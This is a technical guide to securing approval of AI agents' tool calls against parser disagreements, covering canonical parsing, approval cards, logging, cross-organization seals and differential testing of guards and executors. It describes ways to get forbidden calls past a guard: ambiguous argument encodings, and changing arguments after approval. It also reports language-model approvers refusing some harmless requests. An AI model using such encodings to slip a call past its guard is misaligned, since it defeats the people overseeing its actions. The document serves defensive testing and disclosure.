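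### Tying an approval to an action

Other researchers have worked on a related problem, in which the call changes after someone approves it. They usually attach the approval to a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes.

*CAVA*, a 2026 proposal, argues against hashing the raw text of a call, because the same action can be written in many ways and a policy tied to one spelling misses the others. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz describe the opposite case, in which one text can be read as two actions. An approval tied to that text stays valid even when the executor runs the reading that nobody approved. The signatures on the disputed certificates failed for the same reason. *Faramesh* (2026) passes only a canonical version of the action and its hash to the authorization decision. *AID-Guard* (2026) adds a grammar of permitted effects and requires the canonical request to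 match it exactly once.

Weng's *What You Approve Is What Executes* (2026) sets out four conditions for coding agents. A trusted program must produce the approval prompt from the real action, the prompt must include the facts relevant to security, the agent must be unable to alter or answer the prompt, and only the approved action may run. Weng's prototype compares a hash of the approved action with a hash of the action about to run, and it refused all three substituted actions in a small test. The test shows that the code works, but the guarantee holds only if the prototype sees every action. Weng assumes it does and hasn't built the part that would enforce this.

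Kodathala and colleagues built a fuller system, Agent Step-Up (ASU), which is close to the shared parse. A gateway that the agent can't reach converts the call into a record with fixed, typed fields. The gateway denies a call that has an unknown argument, whereas the shared parse would drop the argument. The user approves the record with a passkey on a phone, and the gateway runs the record it stored. If the agent sends different arguments after the approval, the gateway refuses them. In scripted tests, changing the arguments after approval always worked when the approval covered only a session, and never worked against ASU.

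Ordinary agent frameworks vary in this respect. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten and could measure eight approval mechanisms:

| Result | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Ran only the approved arguments | OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen's code approval, MCP Python SDK |
| Resisted changes through its programming interface, but not by someone who could write to its session store | Google ADK |
| Could run changed arguments | LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI, CrewAI |

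Some frameworks, including LangGraph and Agno, run whatever arguments are in the saved state when the agent resumes. Five of the mechanisms tested also ran an approved call twice if someone restored an earlier state. These results describe the default behavior of the versions tested, and a careful integrator can fix several of these problems. A reviewer should check where the framework stores a paused call and who can write there.

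A call that runs exactly as approved can still have an unexpected effect. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* uses "stale consent" for cases where the same approved call does something different because an alias, a query result or other state has changed. For example, a person might approve an email to a mailing list with five members, and someone could add a sixth before the agent sends it. The paper proposes a wrapper that does a dry run of risky calls. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) raises the related problem that several individually acceptable calls can add up to something the user prohibited. Neither problem is a parser differential, and a shared parse would not fix either one.

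### What the approval prompt should show

The approval prompt should be built from the object that the executor will run. Showing the raw text instead doesn't help much, because people easily overlook a repeated name or an escaped letter. A prompt built from the approved schema leaves out undeclared fields, which the executor will still receive unless the shared parse has removed them.

ASU's approval card follows several rules that other prompts could adopt:

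- It shows each value with its type, so the text `"true"` looks different from the logical value `true`.
- It makes invisible characters visible, and it flags long values that it has shortened.
- It lists every recipient, account, web address and file path in the title.
- It keeps argument names apart from the card's own labels, because the agent chooses those names.
- It flags a command that passes code directly to an interpreter.
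- It folds away the agent's explanation and labels it as untrusted.

Course slides from UT Austin add the timing of the action, a hash of any content too long to display, and the conditions that must still hold when the action runs. In their example, an agent publishes a make-up quiz only if the quiz isn't already public and nobody has attempted it.

Kodathala and colleagues tested the card on 15 language models acting as approvers, a role some products already give to models. The models refused 30% of harmful requests when they read only the agent's description and 98% when they read the card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Without those refusals, that figure would have been about 2%. No people took part, so the results don't show how well people would do with either version. An attacker can also mislead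 or wear down a human approver even when the prompt is accurate.

An approval prompt often can't show exactly what a shell command will do. Weng's prototype marks such commands "uninspectable" rather than safe. It still let through 10.0% of 1,330 documented ways to abuse ordinary programs, all of them involving programs on its trusted list. On 28,798 examples of normal use, it marked 87.0% uninspectable, mostly because the program wasn't on that list. A longer list would interrupt users less often but let more abuse through. Tools with a few declared fields avoid much of this problem because the prompt can list the fields and their values.

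### What to log

The log should record the call that ran, which the logs in the earlier attacks did not. With a shared parse, the call that ran is the same object the guard approved, so one entry covers both. Until a team has a shared parse, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz recommend logging both the approved call and what the executor receives. Comparing the two entries would have exposed each of their attacks, but only after it had happened.

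A useful record contains the canonical call and its ID, the guard's verdict, the server that offered the tool, and the version of the approved schema. It should also list any fields the parser dropped and any defaults it added. Writing the record from the parsed object lets a search for a blocked file name find the call even if the original text disguised a letter in the name. Keeping the original text as well lets an investigator see the disguise.

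The log also needs protection. ASU links each entry to the previous one with a keyed hash, so someone without the key can't rewrite the history unnoticed. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the gateway refuses an action if it can't reach the log. This guarantees a record of every action, but it also means a log outage stops the agent. A team might reasonably apply this rule to payments and deletions and let read-only calls continue during an outage.

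### When another organization runs the tool

The shared parse is easiest to deploy when one team controls both the guard and the executor. With MCP, the executor often belongs to someone else, who may have no reason to change it.

The operator can still do most of this alone, without changing the tool server. The harness or gateway can parse the call, remove undeclared fields, fill in defaults, have the guard check the resulting object and send it in canonical form. The tool server then receives each approved field once, under its correct name, so most of its parser's peculiarities no longer matter. Because this setup lacks the seal, the component that writes the canonical text should connect directly to the tool server over an encrypted connection. Otherwise, a gateway in between could change the call after approval, by accident or on purpose.

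If the other organization is willing to check seals, sharing a key with it lets either side produce a valid seal, so neither can prove to an outsider what the other approved. Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for analyzing security protocols, to compare ASU with a version that used a shared key. The shared-key version kept the other main properties they checked, but a third party could no longer verify the approval. A public-key signature makes this possible again because only the signer holds the private key and anyone can check the signature with the public one.

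In this situation, ASU's gateway can issue a signed token that contains the hash of the approved call, the intended recipient, an expiry time and a one-time ID. The receiving service verifies the token before acting, and it must compute the hash from the call it is about to run, because hashing the received text would bring back the weakness of check-then-forward. Both organizations must also use exactly the same canonical form, down to how they write decimal numbers.

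Seals and signatures protect a call on its way to the executor, but a malicious executor can check the seal and then do something else. The operator's real protection against a hostile tool server is to limit what that server receives, so the approved schema should be tied to a particular server and not just to a tool's name. However, whenever a legitimate server adds a required field, calls to it will fail until the operator has reviewed the new schema.

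The organization that runs the tool should also keep its own checks. The gateway in *Bounded Agents* supplements the authorization in the service behind it. In the airline example, the cancellation tool would have refused the cancellation, whatever the guard had approved, if it had checked who owned the reservation using an identity that didn't come from the call's arguments.

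## Testing a stack for disagreements and reporting them

A team can check whether its guard and executor agree by giving both the same bytes and comparing the calls they produce. The check is worth running even on a stack with a shared parse, because the shared parser may also have faults. It takes six steps:

1. List every component that parses the call, with its version and options. Include parsers inside dependencies and the JSON Schema version that each validator applies.
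2. Choose the pairs of components that must agree.
3. Write a thin wrapper for each component in those pairs. The wrapper passes in raw bytes, runs the same code as in production, and returns either the resulting call or a rejection.
4. Run ordinary calls through every wrapper.
5. Run ambiguous inputs through the same wrappers.
6. Sort the results into agreements, disagreements and one-sided rejections.

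### Choosing the pairs

A set of *n* components has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The 11 deployed configurations that Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz compared make 55 pairs, but a stack with four parsers has only 6, and most of those don't need to agree. A pair matters if one component's reading determines whether the call may run and the other's determines what runs.

Suppose a client library passes the model's call to a policy proxy, which approves or denies it. A gateway then chooses a tool server by the tool's name, and the server runs the call.

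| Pair | Must the two agree? |
|---|---|
| Policy proxy and tool server | Yes, because the server acts on the proxy's approval |
| Policy proxy and gateway | Yes, because the gateway could send an approved call to another tool |
| Gateway and tool server | No separate test needed, because if both agree with the proxy on an input, they agree with each other |
| Client library and any of the other three | Only if a person approves calls from the library's version |

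That leaves two pairs to test. If the gateway rewrites messages, the test should give the original message to the proxy and the gateway's output to the server, because the server never receives the text that the proxy checked. In the Envoy AI Gateway demonstration, giving the original message to both would have shown agreement and missed the attack.

### Running the comparison

The wrapper should run the product's own code, because calling the parsing library directly can miss options that the product sets. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz started one MCP SDK's server and sent it calls over an in-memory connection. For the other SDK, they passed raw bytes to its HTTP handler.

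Their wrappers returned the tool's name and its sorted arguments, with a type label on each value, so the text `"12"` and the number `12` counted as different. The program that compared the results did no parsing, because that would have added another parser with its own quirks.

The team should test ordinary calls first because they show whether the test works. If two components disagree about one, either a wrapper is faulty or the components already differ in daily use, perhaps over a default value. The team should resolve that disagreement before trying unusual calls. Calls from the agent's logs make good controls, and a plainly broken document shows whether the wrappers report rejections correctly.

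The set of ambiguous inputs can be small. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz used 49 argument documents and three schemas for their main comparison:

| What the inputs varied | Number |
|---|---|
| Exact repeats of a name | 7 |
| A name with a null character at the end | 4 |
| A name in different letter case | 11 |
| Integers too large for 64 bits | 20 |
| Other type problems, such as a number in quotation marks | 4 |
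| Escaped letters | 3 |
| Schemas with defaults or version-dependent keywords | 3 |

Varied test cases are more useful here than many similar ones, since the 20 large integers mostly tested one behavior. The researchers have released their test harness without the parts that would identify components whose faults have so far been reported only privately.

Once the results are in, each one falls into one of three groups:

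| Result | What happened | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Both components returned the same call, or both rejected the input | Nothing for this input |
| Disagreement | Both accepted the input but returned different calls | Find out whether a permission decision depends on the difference |
| One-sided rejection | Only one component accepted the input | Confirm that the guard denies any call it can't parse |

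Some guards let a call through when their parser returns an error, so the executor may run it unchecked.

### Two earlier successes

*Differential testing* gives the same input to several programs that should behave alike and compares the results. Testers normally need to know the right answer for each input, which is impractical for millions of unusual documents. With differential testing, they can instead investigate the inputs on which the programs disagree.

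*Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* (Brubaker, Jana and colleagues, 2014) applied the method to the certificates behind secure websites. The team collected 243,246 real certificates by scanning the internet, then assembled new ones, called frankencerts, by taking most fields from randomly chosen certificates and adding random extensions. They signed the results with test authorities that every program trusted and made sure the issuer's name matched, because otherwise the programs would have stopped before reaching the rules under test. Test inputs for an agent stack must also pass the early checks, since a call with a nonexistent tool name may fail before anything reads its arguments.

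The researchers ran 8,127,600 frankencerts through the tested programs. Fewer than 1% exposed a difference, but these revealed 208 distinct discrepancies, which they traced to 15 root causes. Of the 16 problems they list, 12 occurred with no certificate in their collection, so tests with ordinary traffic would have missed them.

One of these was in the encryption library GnuTLS. Certificates in the oldest format have no field for whether the holder may issue certificates to others. GnuTLS was supposed to accept such a certificate as an authority only if the user's machine already trusted it directly. A mix-up between two settings made it accept others as well, so the holder of an ordinary certificate could forge one for any website. None of the 51 certificates in GnuTLS's test suite were in the old format.

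T-Reqs did similar work for HTTP request smuggling in 2021. Researchers at Northeastern University and Akamai built it, The Daily Swig reported. Earlier research had mostly altered the two headers that mark where a request's body ends. T-Reqs generated requests from a grammar, altered any part of them, and tested 10 popular proxies and servers in pairs. Kaan Onarlioglu of Akamai called the results "a laundry list of brand new vulnerabilities". Several affected vendors began using the tool in their own testing. *HTTP Request Synchronization Defeats Discrepancy Attacks* (2025) also credits it with finding many more vulnerabilities in popular servers.

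According to *The HTTP Garden* (Kallus, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2024), T-Reqs parsed what each proxy forwarded with a single reference parser, which could read the text differently from the proxy. T-Reqs also missed faults in the servers behind the proxies, and because it generated only single requests, it couldn't find faults that need several messages on one connection. The paper's own system records how servers interpret requests as well as how proxies change them. It found 122 discrepancies, of which maintainers had fixed 68 when the paper appeared.

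Tests should also cover responses. *The Silent Danger in HTTP*, by Mu, Chen and colleagues, tested 19 HTTP implementations and included responses, which earlier tools had overlooked. In an agent stack, that means checking which call the harness matches to each result.

### What differential testing can't show

Two parsers can agree on every test input and still disagree on others. A long run without disagreements doesn't give a probability of safety either, because an attacker looks for the one input that the test left out. Brubaker and colleagues missed a serious GnuTLS fault because only malformed certificates triggered it, and all of their test certificates followed the grammar.

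The method also doesn't show which program is right. In one test, an authority that could issue only end-user certificates issued one to a holder that was also an authority. The standard allows this, but only two libraries accepted the certificate, one of them because it ignored the restriction. A majority vote would have marked the single correct implementation, GnuTLS, as faulty.

Comparing programs' results does not reveal a mistake they all make. This is a serious limitation for certificates, but it matters less between a guard and an executor, because the guard still checks the call that will run, even though that call may not be what the sender meant.

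Comparing only the parsed calls also misses differences that arise later, in a shell or file system, so tests of tools that handle paths or commands need to check the final effect.

### What MCP's conformance tests cover

Conformance tests compare a program with a specification rather than with another program. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiering System* lists its official tests as available on January 23, 2026, and the first ranking of official SDKs a month later. It requires a 100% pass rate for the top tier and 80% for the second, with no minimum for the third. No tier requires experimental features or protocol extensions.

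The conformance tests now follow the specification more closely. According to Model Context Protocol, a new protocol feature needs a conformance test and a file that links every "MUST" and "SHOULD" to a check or a documented exclusion. Carleton (2026), the maintainer who leads the conformance work, says the July revision was the first to require such tests. Carleton also introduced a hosted service for testing deployed clients and servers, and said in an earlier talk that the tests also simulate attacks.

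Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework* carries a warning that it is unstable. *Conformance evidence*, a document published with an MCP package, used an alpha release of it in late August. The document describes its results as evidence rather than certification, and records the exact test version, the code revision and the date. Because the suite is still changing, a team's own test records should contain the same details.

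A pass rate describes an SDK in one role, either client or server. According to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)*, the PHP SDK's server passed all 67 checks in an August audit, but its client passed only 10 of 50, mostly because it lacked login features. That left the SDK in the third tier. The Python and TypeScript SDK versions that Sun and colleagues examined each failed to enforce more than a dozen requirements, even though they passed every applicable check in the official suite.

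A perfect score is not evidence that an SDK handles ambiguous messages safely. Checks drawn from a specification can cover only what it requires, and in November Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz were still asking for MCP to require a single valid reading of every argument object. Two SDKs could therefore both score 100% and keep different copies of a repeated argument. A conformance test can, however, check that headers match the body, because that is a firm requirement. Before relying on the suite for either case, a reviewer should look for the specific check in its source code.

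### Deciding which disagreements matter

The first step is to shorten the list of results, since some inputs lose their ambiguity in transit and many others share a cause. Kallus and colleagues keep an input only if at least one proxy forwards it in a form that still makes servers disagree. They then group the remaining inputs by which pairs of servers disagree. A team testing an agent can find out which inputs stay ambiguous in its own stack by sending each one from everywhere an attacker could write and recording what reaches the guard and the executor.

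Another of their filters discards differences that the HTTP standards permit, which keeps the number of reports manageable. Using it when testing an agent stack would be a mistake. The JSON standard permits parsers to treat repeated names in an object differently, so the filter would discard the kind of disagreement that let ordinary CouchDB users become administrators.

For each remaining disagreement, the team needs to know whether the guard's decision depends on the affected field and what the executor would do with the other value. The team can postpone a disagreement over a comment field that nothing reads, but not one over an account number. Finally, the team does a complete run on its own machines, with a harmless action in place of the dangerous one. An ordinary permitted call should run and an openly forbidden one should fail. If the forbidden call runs, the guard's policy is broken,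 and the test provides no evidence about parsing.

### Why similar faults get different severity scores

Published advisories score severity from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The scores for three closely related faults are far apart, partly because the scorers made different assumptions about where the harm occurs:

| Fault | Score | Harm to the component itself | Harm to other systems |
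|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Go SDK, letter case | 7.0 (CVSS 4.0) | None | High for confidentiality and integrity |
| MCP Go SDK, null character | 8.2 (CVSS 4.0) | High for integrity | Low for integrity |
| Envoy AI Gateway, letter case | 3.7 (CVSS 3.1) | Low for integrity | Not counted |

OSV's advisories on letter case and on the null character describe the same two consequences in the same words, but their scores put most of the harm in different places. The gateway's score in the GitLab Advisory Database uses an older version of the scoring system, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two.

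The effect of the assumptions is easy to calculate for the gateway. CVSS 3.1 adds a value for how easy the attack is (2.22 here) to a value for its harm (1.41). The total is 3.63, which rounds up to 3.7. Now suppose the scorer had assumed high harm to confidentiality and integrity in another system, as in the Go SDK's letter-case advisory. The harm value would be 5.76, and the formula multiplies the total by 1.08 when harm spreads to another system:

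1.08 × (2.22 + 5.76) ≈ 8.62, which rounds up to 8.7

The gateway's code is the same in both calculations, but the fault's real severity depends on the rest of the stack. If no policy check comes before the gateway, a client gains little by disguising a request that it could send openly. If there is a check, the fault can expose every restricted tool behind the gateway, unless the tool server does its own authorization. The harm also depends on what those tools do, since a tool that sends payments can do more damage than one that sends greetings.

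Operators should therefore rescore these advisories for their own stacks. A team that automatically postpones fixes for advisories scored below 4.0 would have postponed the gateway fix, even if the gateway was directly behind its policy proxy.

### Who should fix a fault in the combination

If one component breaks a written rule, its maintainers should fix it. Envoy AI Gateway, for example, ignored letter case where JSON-RPC forbids it, so the fix was clearly its maintainers' responsibility. Responsibility is less clear when both components follow the standard.

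Kallus and colleagues disagree with a suggestion from the T-Reqs research that nobody should be held responsible for such faults, and argue that everyone should be. Their argument rests on a duty to follow the standard, which doesn't help when the standard allows both readings. Their example of the HAProxy proxy is more useful. HAProxy already followed the HTTP standards when it forwarded lengths with leading zeros, but the LiteSpeed web server misread them. HAProxy's maintainer changed the proxy anyway, which protected the LiteSpeed servers behind it.

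The operator of an agent stack is often the only party who knows that two particular components run together. The operator should first protect its own users, for example by rejecting the ambiguous input before it reaches the guard, and then report the disagreement to both projects. Each report should include both components' names, versions and settings, the exact input, both resulting calls, and an explanation of who could deliver that input. The operator should also tell each project that the other has a report, so that they don't make incompatible changes.

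### Reporting privately

A public report can give attackers a working method before users have a fix. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz sent nine private reports to eight projects, submitting each as soon as they confirmed that a disagreement affected security. While a report is open, their paper identifies the component only by a letter, and their released code leaves out its version and test inputs. They plan to restore these details once the reports close. They acknowledge that someone who knows a component well might still recognize it from its behavior.

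The researchers chose not to report the vLLM streaming fault that produced a file path that wasn't in the original call. The fault occurs only when a call repeats an argument name, and no model did this in the raw text they could see. They also reasoned that an attacker who could insert a repeated name in transit would already control the call. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it depends on how current models behave, so the decision is worth revisiting when models change.

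Teams should run their tests only on systems they own or have permission to test. For a tool server that another organization runs, that usually means installing a local copy.

### When to test again

The tests need to be run again whenever any parser gets a new version or different options, or when the approved schema or the order of components changes. Waiting for security notices isn't enough, because they can come late. Envoy AI Gateway's advisory came after a two-week delay.

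Upgrading the programming language can also change how a component reads its input, even if nobody edits the component's code. Python 3.6 began accepting underscores between digits when converting text to a number. Kallus and colleagues found several Python web servers that used this conversion to read message lengths. This allowed request smuggling when the servers ran behind certain proxies.

Fixes need testing as much as upgrades do, as the MCP Go SDK's change of parser showed. Google and Akamai each deployed a fix for an HTTP smuggling fault, but Kallus and colleagues could still get around both fixes. After a fix, the team should rerun all the inputs, including those that passed before.

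If one of 11 components changes, only the 10 pairs that include it need a direct comparison. A gateway is an exception, because an upgrade can change what it forwards to every component behind it. In the four-part stack above, upgrading the gateway requires retesting the policy proxy against the tool server, even though neither has changed.

Saving the earlier results makes these runs quick to review, because only the differences need attention. The test can start automatically whenever the list of installed versions changes. Providers may change hosted services without announcing a new version, so the parts of the stack that depend on those services need tests on a regular schedule.
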